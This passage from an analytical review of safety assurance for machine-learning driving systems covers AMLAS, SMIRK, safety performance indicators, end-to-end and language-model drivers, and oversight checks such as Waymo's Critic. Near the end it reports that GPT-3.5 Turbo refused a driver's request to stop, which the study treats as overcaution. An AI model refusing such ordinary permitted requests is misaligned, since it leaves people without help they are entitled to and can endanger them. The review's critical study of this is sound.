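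The haze result leaves MLR2 open as well. The requirement includes high fog, but Hawkins does not match the fog levels to settings of the haze filter, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.5 is enough. In the example, the network is also meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the published result compares it only with the limit of 0.9. The verification method, DeepCert, was presented for image classifiers. A detector must also put a box in the right place, so the developers need to explain how the method covers that.

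Hawkins presents the example as one pass through a process that a manufacturer would repeat many times, and suggests that the results might lead the engineers to limit how much fog the car can drive in. The gaps therefore don't suggest that BSI would accept such a detector for the road, but they show that a neat diagram can contain a step that doesn't follow.

### SMIRK, a complete safety case for a small system

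Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and published the code, the data and all 34 artifacts that AMLAS prescribes. SMIRK runs only in a simulator. It is a level 1 system, so a driver remains in charge. Its ODD is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

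A radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A camera network then classifies each object as a pedestrian or not. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the part of the image around the object and reconstructs it. It was trained to do this on the training images, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object, which SMIRK rejects. A few rules then check that the result is physically plausible. If the object passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

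The requirements directly limit missed pedestrians, false detections and position errors at one confidence threshold, so they avoid the weak inference from average precision to safety in the stop-sign example. Borg and colleagues also divided the simulator's eight human figures into separate sets, with three for development, two for internal tests and three for verification (a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker). Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network led the verification.

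| Verification result | Limit | Camera network alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

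Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The requirement as written is that in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the network misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. With the autoencoder, it achieves this in only 97.7 per cent of sequences. The results pass because the published tables use a failure limit of 3 per cent instead of the required 1 per cent. The camera network alone would have met either limit, but it had too many false detections.

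The averages also hide which pedestrians the system misses more often in exchange for fewer false detections. Within 50 metres, the autoencoder raised the number of missed pedestrians from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involved the construction worker, presumably because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training data. Borg and colleagues identify children as the most problematic group, but within 80 metres children account for only 294 of the 2,972 misses. Their log of known errors covers partly hidden people, distant children and the autoencoder's poor performance at close range, but it omits the construction worker, even though readers can calculate his share of the misses from the published tables.

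In use, the consequences could be worse than expected from the miss rate, because SMIRK never reconsiders an object it has rejected. If it mistakenly rejected a person once, it would not brake for them.

Borg and colleagues made SMIRK reject whatever it did not recognise because they judged that, at level 1, a driver could still brake for a pedestrian the system missed but could do nothing about sudden braking for something that wasn't there. At level 3 or 4 no driver is watching, so the car must not ignore a person it does not recognise. A manufacturer that reused SMIRK's safety case at those levels would have to start again from the hazard analysis.

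The system tests show a different kind of gap, between meeting a requirement and preventing the harm it addresses. Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, so that every pair of conditions was covered. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25, as its requirements specify, but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a person 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and had hardly slowed when it hit them. In the other, the person started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the collision. Perhaps no brake could have prevented these collisions, but a safety case for the whole vehicle would have to explain why they are acceptable.

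Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain little beyond what the researchers put there, so the network has seen very few objects that it might mistake for a person. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and the researchers suspect that more realistic signatures could change the results. The industrial partners also worried about liability, and the project had to remove most traces of who had contributed what. This suggests that manufacturers may be reluctant to publish their own safety cases.

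### Complete paperwork and an unsafe network

Critics argue that a manufacturer can produce every required document and still release an unsafe network. The two published examples support this criticism. The stop-sign developers have an artifact for each stage, but meeting their central performance requirement does not ensure that the safety requirement above it is met. SMIRK has all 34 artifacts, but one of them records a pass for a result that fails the requirement as written.

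Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, attribute the problem partly to timing. In their experience, car makers commonly write the safety argument last, from the documents a standard required. Such an argument tends to follow the available evidence. In the pedestrian example, a team with 60,000 daytime encounters and few at night would be tempted to make a general claim about pedestrians and cite the daytime report. Writing a separate claim for night first would have made the missing evidence obvious.

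Loba and colleagues want engineers to draft the safety argument in the concept phase and revise it with every iteration of the system. Engineers would write a preliminary version after the requirements, write an interim version after the first design and tests, and complete an operational version before release. This should expose missing evidence while there is still time to collect it. Loba and colleagues base their proposal on experience, earlier literature and an illustrative example, and do not show that cars developed this way have fewer accidents. An early argument can also be wrong, and a team that has worked on it for years may be reluctant to give it up.

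Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, is meant to counter that reluctance by making objections part of the safety case. *A Scalable Framework* describes its main additions. A defeater is a reason a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, and the developers must refute it or explicitly accept the remaining risk. A side claim states what must be true for a step to be valid. The method also limits the steps to five kinds: making an abstract claim concrete, substituting one claim for another, breaking a claim into parts, calculating, and bringing in evidence.

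In the stop-sign example, moving from SR1 to MLR1 substitutes one claim for another, and the side claim would be "any network with a mean average precision of at least 0.90 detects stop signs in 95 per cent of images within 80 metres". Once this is written down, a competent reviewer can find its defeater, the network that meets the precision requirement but detects only 90 of 100 signs. In ordinary GSN, the same step can be drawn as just an arrow between two boxes, so a reviewer may not question it.

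Developers can record only the objections, or defeaters, that they think of, and they may refute these too easily. *A Scalable Framework* lists confirmation bias and the handling of remaining doubts among the method's unsolved problems.

### Indicators that can refute a claim

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, offers an answer that relies less on imagination. It has developers attach safety performance indicators to the claims in their safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing it means the claim is false or at least in serious doubt. Unlike a KPI, which can be any measure of how well the network performs, a safety performance indicator is tied to a particular claim.

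The manufacturer can use fleet data to check the claim that the second sensor misses only 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians the camera network misses. In the fleet of 500 cars described earlier, the camera network misses about 6 people a day at its permitted rate, so both sensors should miss the same person about once every 167 days. Some of these joint misses come to light because a sensor reports the person too late and the car brakes hard. If the claim were true, the probability of two joint misses in one week would be less than 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer could therefore set the threshold at two in a week and restrict the service when the fleet reaches it, without first agreeing on what went wrong.

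Stop signs are easier to monitor than pedestrians because most stay in one place. A manufacturer with an accurate map could count how often its cars pass a mapped sign without detecting it, and compare that with the accepted number of misses per 1,000 miles. This would test the claim that matters for the vehicle, regardless of the network's mean average precision. The map would not help with temporary signs or false detections.

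Indicators can also miss dangers. In the earlier example of a wet winter, an indicator based on disagreements between camera and lidar would have looked reassuring as the danger grew. For the rarest and most serious events, an indicator may change only after somebody has been hurt.

Hobbs and colleagues, whom Loba and colleagues cite, argue that developers can read ISO 26262 to mean that they should produce a safety case just before release, and UL 4600 to mean that they should build the product around the safety case. Loba and colleagues add that ISO 26262 in principle lets engineers return to earlier steps, so the difference is partly in how companies use the standards.

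### Independent reviews

Outside reviewers can look for objections that a development team has missed or has reasons to play down. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its safety case and remote assistance programmes against industry standards and best practices. An audit of a programme mainly examines how a company builds and maintains its safety case, rather than checking every claim in it.

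In the first quarter of 2026, Aurora, which operates driverless lorries in the United States, hired Edge Case to review its safety case. Over three months, Edge Case, which specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, examined the structure of the entire safety case and a sample of claims that it selected itself. It compared them with safety elements from NHTSA, with UL 4600 and ISO 26262, and with best practices from an industry consortium.

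Edge Case announced in June that Aurora's safety case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". It also reported that evidence supported Aurora's safety claims. Aurora also appears to use measurable indicators, since its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) has a section on safety performance indicators.

Reviewing the whole structure can reveal a missing branch, such as an argument about rain. Sampling is less likely to find a single bad claim. If one of 1,000 claims is badly wrong, a random sample of 100 has a one in ten chance of including it. Experienced reviewers can improve those odds by choosing the claims that most others depend on. Edge Case's announcement does not give the sample size or the problems the review found, and it does not mention neural networks, so it is weak evidence about any particular detector.

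Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, also sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case disclosed this in the announcement and stated that Urmson does not select projects or review or influence the content of reports. Even so, Aurora chose and retained its own reviewer, and Edge Case had an interest in keeping a client led by one of its directors. Publishing the sampled claims, the objections raised and Aurora's answers would let outsiders judge the review without relying on either company's independence.

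## Does the approach carry over to end-to-end and language-model driving systems?

The stop-sign detector and SMIRK's camera network each have a defined task, so their developers could make and test a claim about that task. End-to-end networks go straight from sensor data to a planned path or driving commands, so they may never produce a list of pedestrians to compare with the labels. The 2019 white paper leaves these networks out without giving a separate reason, but they lack the modular structure it recommends.

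The term has since widened. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call a system end-to-end if its developers train all of it towards the final path or action, even if it detects objects along the way. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov similarly says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the phrase describes how engineers train a network, which can still have several parts.

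### What happens to the four steps

Many end-to-end networks learn by imitation. The input is a recording from the car's sensors, and the label is what the human driver did next. This is still supervised, offline training, but no one has to label the recordings by hand. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the network drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties. The white paper doesn't cover that method, although it can also take place before release.

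The training therefore fits the white paper fairly well, but the rest of the process has to change:

| Step | Pedestrian detector | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Limit on missed pedestrians | Limits on collisions, close encounters and broken traffic rules |
| Specify | Rules for drawing boxes | Rules for choosing which drivers and situations to imitate |
| Develop and Evaluate | Compare boxes with labels | Compare paths with the human's, or let the network drive in a simulator |
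| Deploy and Monitor | Count disagreements between camera and lidar | Count hard braking, interventions and collisions |

Comparing a network's path with a human driver's is a poor test because several paths can be safe. If the driver overtook a parked van and the network waits behind it, the difference counts as an error, even though waiting may be safer. A network can also score well while barely using its cameras. Guan and colleagues describe research showing that some models relied heavily on the car's own speed and motion. This can produce good scores on straight roads because the human driver usually carried on as before.

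### How a one-centimetre error leaves the lane

Suppose a network's steering error moves the car 1 centimetre to the right every tenth of a second. A human would notice the growing offset and remove a tenth of it at each step. The network has seen few recordings of cars away from the middle of the lane, because human drivers seldom stray, and its steering there adds a tenth instead. In this invented example, the offset d follows

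d_new = r × d_old + 1 cm,

where r is 0.9 for someone who corrects and 1.1 for the network.

| Time | Offset with correction | Offset with the network | Error in a replayed recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7 cm | 16 cm | 1 cm |
| 2 s | 9 cm | 57 cm | 1 cm |
| 3 s | 10 cm | 164 cm | 1 cm |

A car 1.8 metres wide has 85 centimetres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, so it crosses the line after about 2.4 seconds. An open-loop test, which replays a recording, does not reveal this problem because it puts the car back on the human's path before every image, as the last column shows. In a closed-loop test, the network's own actions determine the next image.

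Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such growth can be unavoidable. They constructed control problems in which small disturbances die away by themselves. In these problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from an expert's recordings, whatever its training algorithm, can make errors in use that grow exponentially with the number of steps, relative to its errors on the recordings. In their simulations, applying no control at all eventually worked better than every learned imitator. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary driving is this hard to imitate.

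It also leaves room for remedies. One is to have the network commit to several actions at a time, which *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies. But if a car moving at 50 km/h carries out eight actions without new sensor input, at ten actions a second, it travels 11 metres before it can react to a child. Another remedy is to train on more varied situations. Developers can require this in the dataset specification, for instance with a quota of examples in which the car starts off-centre and recovers. ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving network that Guan and colleagues discuss, used artificial disturbances of this kind.

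### What the companies have built

Waymo explains its design in two posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The chip company NVIDIA describes the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA in Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, and its language-based driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Understanding AI describes the design used by Wayve, a British company, and Futurum Group's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London’s Roads* gives the launch date. Understanding AI and Teslarati report Tesla's reasoning from talks by its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy.

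| System | Design | Use | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Hybrid: trained end-to-end, but with separate parts and a language model for unusual scenes | Driverless taxis | Checkable objects, a separate check on each path, simulation, readiness reviews |
| NVIDIA DRIVE AV | End-to-end system beside a conventional one | Mercedes-Benz CLA, with a supervising driver | Redundancy, certified processes and hardware platform |
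| NVIDIA Alpamayo | Language model that explains and plans | Research model, tested on roads | Readable reasoning, simulation |
| Wayve | One foundation model for the whole driving task | Supervised rides in London since 3 September 2026 | Simulation, structured safety case |
| Tesla | End-to-end | Tesla's own cars | Tools for inspecting the network, learned simulator |

NVIDIA calls the CLA's system "Level 2++", which is still level 2, so the driver must watch the road. According to a statement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Wayve plans to put its driving software into level 4 cars built by partner manufacturers. Uber will own and operate the cars, and the two companies plan to expand to more than ten markets.

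Waymo's low crash rates are evidence for the safety of a hybrid design. A company that uses a single network with no separate check on its paths can't cite them as evidence for its own system. The distinction between the designs isn't clear, though. Understanding AI points out that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but could find no details about it.

The safety case carries over more easily than the component model, although the evidence supporting it changes. Wayve, for example, has advertised a job defining top-level claims, arguments and evidence for its robotaxis, covering functional safety, SOTIF, AI safety and monitoring after release.

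### Outputs that engineers can check

The part of Waymo's network that generates paths receives learned numerical summaries that no person can read, along with objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Engineers can compare the objects with labels, much as they would for a separate detector, so most of the white paper's process applies to that output.

However, the path can depend on the unreadable summaries as well as the object list. The network may therefore plan a path through a pedestrian who is on the list, or steer around one who is missing from it. Guan and colleagues warn that a correct intermediate result does not guarantee a safe action. In Liao and colleagues' experiment with SparseDrive, collisions fell while the detection score got slightly worse. A limit on missed pedestrians is still useful, but these systems also need a separate limit on what the car does about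 the pedestrians it has detected.

Alpamayo-R1 also outputs a short written explanation of each decision. Reinforcement learning improved the agreement between explanation and action by 37 per cent. Agreement does not show that the stated reason caused the action, because a network could produce a fitting explanation for a path it chose on other grounds. An assessor could test this by changing the scene, for example by removing the pedestrian named in the explanation and seeing whether the car still brakes.

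### A second stack or a limit on the path

In the CLA, a conventional safety stack runs in parallel with the end-to-end system and duplicates its sensing, planning and execution. Developers can specify and test the conventional stack in the usual way. Kani cites the car's Euro NCAP result, the best overall safety score of 2025, along with certifications of NVIDIA's cybersecurity process and operating system and an outside assessment against UN safety requirements. None of this evidence shows how often the conventional stack catches an error by the end-to-end system. The Euro NCAP score also covers crash protection, which does not depend on either stack. The benefit of adding the conventional stack depends on how often both stacks fail together, as with camera and lidar.

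Waymo instead uses a version of the doer/checker arrangement, checking every path its network proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Suppose the network plans to drive at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, and the car needs 26 metres to stop. The check can allow another 4 metres, about 0.3 seconds, before it has to intervene. That calculation is easy to verify, but it is right only if the check receives the pedestrian's correct position.

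Waymo also describes this layer as AI-based, so the layer needs its own assurance argument. The posts don't report how often it intervenes or how many bad paths it lets through. Guan and colleagues want developers to report these figures, because a check can be so strict that the car freezes in traffic or so lenient that it does little. The "verified envelope" is still more an aim than a published result, and Guan and colleagues note that formal verification of end-to-end driving networks lags far behind benchmark testing.

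### Driving in simulation

Closed-loop simulation has produced the most published results. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters than a baseline. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) tested another language-based model in AlpaSim, an open-source simulator. Reinforcement learning cut the rate at which the model left the road from 24 to 12 per cent, but its progress along the route fell from 54 to 48 per cent. It had close encounters in 41 per cent of the tests and was at fault in 11 per cent. A safety case that used only the at-fault figure would depend heavily on how the simulator assigns blame.

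These are research models tested without a manufacturer's full set of safeguards, so the rates do not predict how a finished car would perform. The tests are also small. *FlashDrive* (2026) sped up a driving model and compared it with the original on 100 recorded scenes in AlpaSim. The collision rate fell from 19 to 15 per cent, which the paper presents as evidence that the speed-up did not compromise safety. If the results are treated as independent samples of 100, they are consistent with anything from a fall of 14 percentage points to a rise of 6. Even 100 scenes without a collision would show only that the true collision rate is probably below about 3 per cent.

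Developers can run far more scenes than that. Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles a week. It is harder to establish that the simulator is accurate, especially when it is itself a trained network. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) describes one such simulator, which Wayve has released for validation. At Waymo, the driving software, the simulator and the "Critic" that looks for bad driving all derive from the same foundation model. Waymo introduced the Critic so that the driving software would not be "grading its own homework", but their shared origin weakens that separation. If the foundation model represents scooter riders badly, the simulator could portray them unrealistically, the car could mishandle them and the Critic could overlook them.

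Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, narrows part of this gap by inserting simulated hazards while a real lorry drives, so the test uses real brakes and tyres. Comparing different kinds of test also helps. Guan and colleagues report that safety-aware scores from recorded scenes predict closed-loop results better than distance from the human's path does, but still misrank some systems. They recommend using at least one test of each kind.

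### Language models and the June 2026 appraisal

A language model can apply general knowledge that the driving data lacks. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead while the lane beside it is clear, and the model can suggest another route. Waymo limits the model to such hints because it finds these models too slow for real-time control and weak at judging positions. NVIDIA puts Alpamayo-R1's response time at 99 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies the written reasoning, which makes the model easier to inspect, as the main source of delay in a later version.

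In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover examined what the standards offer for such models. They ran Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes a driver's spoken request and has a language model choose a command for the car. They tested four models on a laptop, giving each one 30 requests.

| Model | Mean response | Longest response | Distance at 50 km/h during the longest |
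|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s, language model only | 105 s | 1.5 km |

When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. In another test, the driver asked to slow down and move right, but the transcript was empty and the system ordered a lane change to the left. The models' outputs matched the program's keyword rules in 57 to 70 per cent of cases, but this is a poor measure of safety because those rules turn "Please speed up" into a lane change.

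A test of thirty requests can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. The models are no longer current and ran outside a car, so the reported times will soon be out of date. The refusal is the more lasting finding. Training a general-purpose model to decline some requests may be sensible for a chatbot, but in a car it is dangerous if the model declines a request to stop.

Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a failure of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as behaviour in line with human values and the system's intended purpose. They object that the specification covers alignment in only a few short sections. It suggests measures such as adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification and reward modelling. For a purchased language model, specifying values may amount to giving it a written instruction, and nobody has shown that such instructions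 are reliable in a safety-critical vehicle. Reward modelling requires further training, which is expensive and usually controlled by the model's provider.

They report that ISO 21448 already covers latency, but that the tested models did not provide the short, bounded response times a safety argument under the standard would need. They also find that existing standards do not address whether a language model keeps a consistent view of the scene from one moment to the next.

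The paper divides the work between "upstream" and "downstream". Upstream, the provider controls the data, the training and the model's general behaviour. Downstream, the vehicle maker chooses the model and the computer, tests them together on driving tasks, and adds guardrails and monitoring. This division leaves a large gap in the white paper's artifacts, because the vehicle maker can write the requirements and test reports, but the dataset specification, hyperparameters and training baseline belong to the provider, which may not disclose them. Feakins and colleagues leave open what obligations each side has to the other.

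Training a model in-house only partly solves this problem, because the model can still inherit weaknesses from another company's model. Alpamayo-R1 builds on Cosmos-Reason, an NVIDIA model whose training included reasoning produced by another company's model, DeepSeek-R1. A complete record of Alpamayo-R1's inherited weaknesses would have to include any that came from DeepSeek-R1.

### Can evidence about the whole vehicle replace modules?

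Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". Part of the argument is that safety is easier to prove when engineers know what each part of a system should do, because they can test it separately and trace a failure to its source. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, adds in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the largest models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, but *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), an academic comparison, also identifies lack of interpretability as a significant weakness of end-to-end systems.

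The opposing view is that the boundaries between modules themselves cause failures. A detector's list of objects discards information the planner could have used, and detection scores are only loosely related to safe driving. Elluswamy says Tesla once preferred modules because they were easier to debug, but found human values too hard to write as code. The stop-sign example supports this view more than its designers intended, since a detector could meet its precision target and still violate the higher-level safety requirement. Testing the vehicle's behaviour directly avoids having to infer safety from the detector's precision.

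The drawback is the amount of evidence required. In the running example, the car is allowed at most one unhandled pedestrian encounter per million hours. Showing this directly takes about 3 million hours of driving without such an encounter. A fleet of 500 cars driving 12 hours a day would need 500 days, during which nobody could change the software. Wayve's main argument for simulation starts from this problem. *Building Worlds to Evaluate Wheels* (Kembhavi, 2025) notes that road testing becomes less efficient as visible errors become rarer.

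Testing the camera network alone takes only 3,000 hours, but its permitted miss rate assumes that lidar misses just 1 in 1,000 of the people the camera misses. Checking that assumption takes about 3,000 camera misses in which lidar detects the person every time, and at the permitted rate, ordinary driving would again take 3 million hours to produce them. Modules reduce the testing needed only because engineers can study such misses without waiting for them in ordinary driving, for instance by staging pedestrians in heavy rain at night and recording what each sensor detects. They can't do this with a network that outputs only a path, because the path doesn't show whether the camera missed someone.

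That is a good reason to keep checkable outputs, but they don't require the hand-built modules of 2019. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes separate services that engineers can inspect but that learn together. It describes module-by-module assurance as valuable but predicts that the present method will reach its limits because of circular reasoning, presumably where each module's correctness depends on context supplied by the others. Wayve and the University of Warwick are working on the alternative in Innovate UK Business Connect's *DriveSafeAI* project, which aims to develop independent methods for validating AI-based driving.
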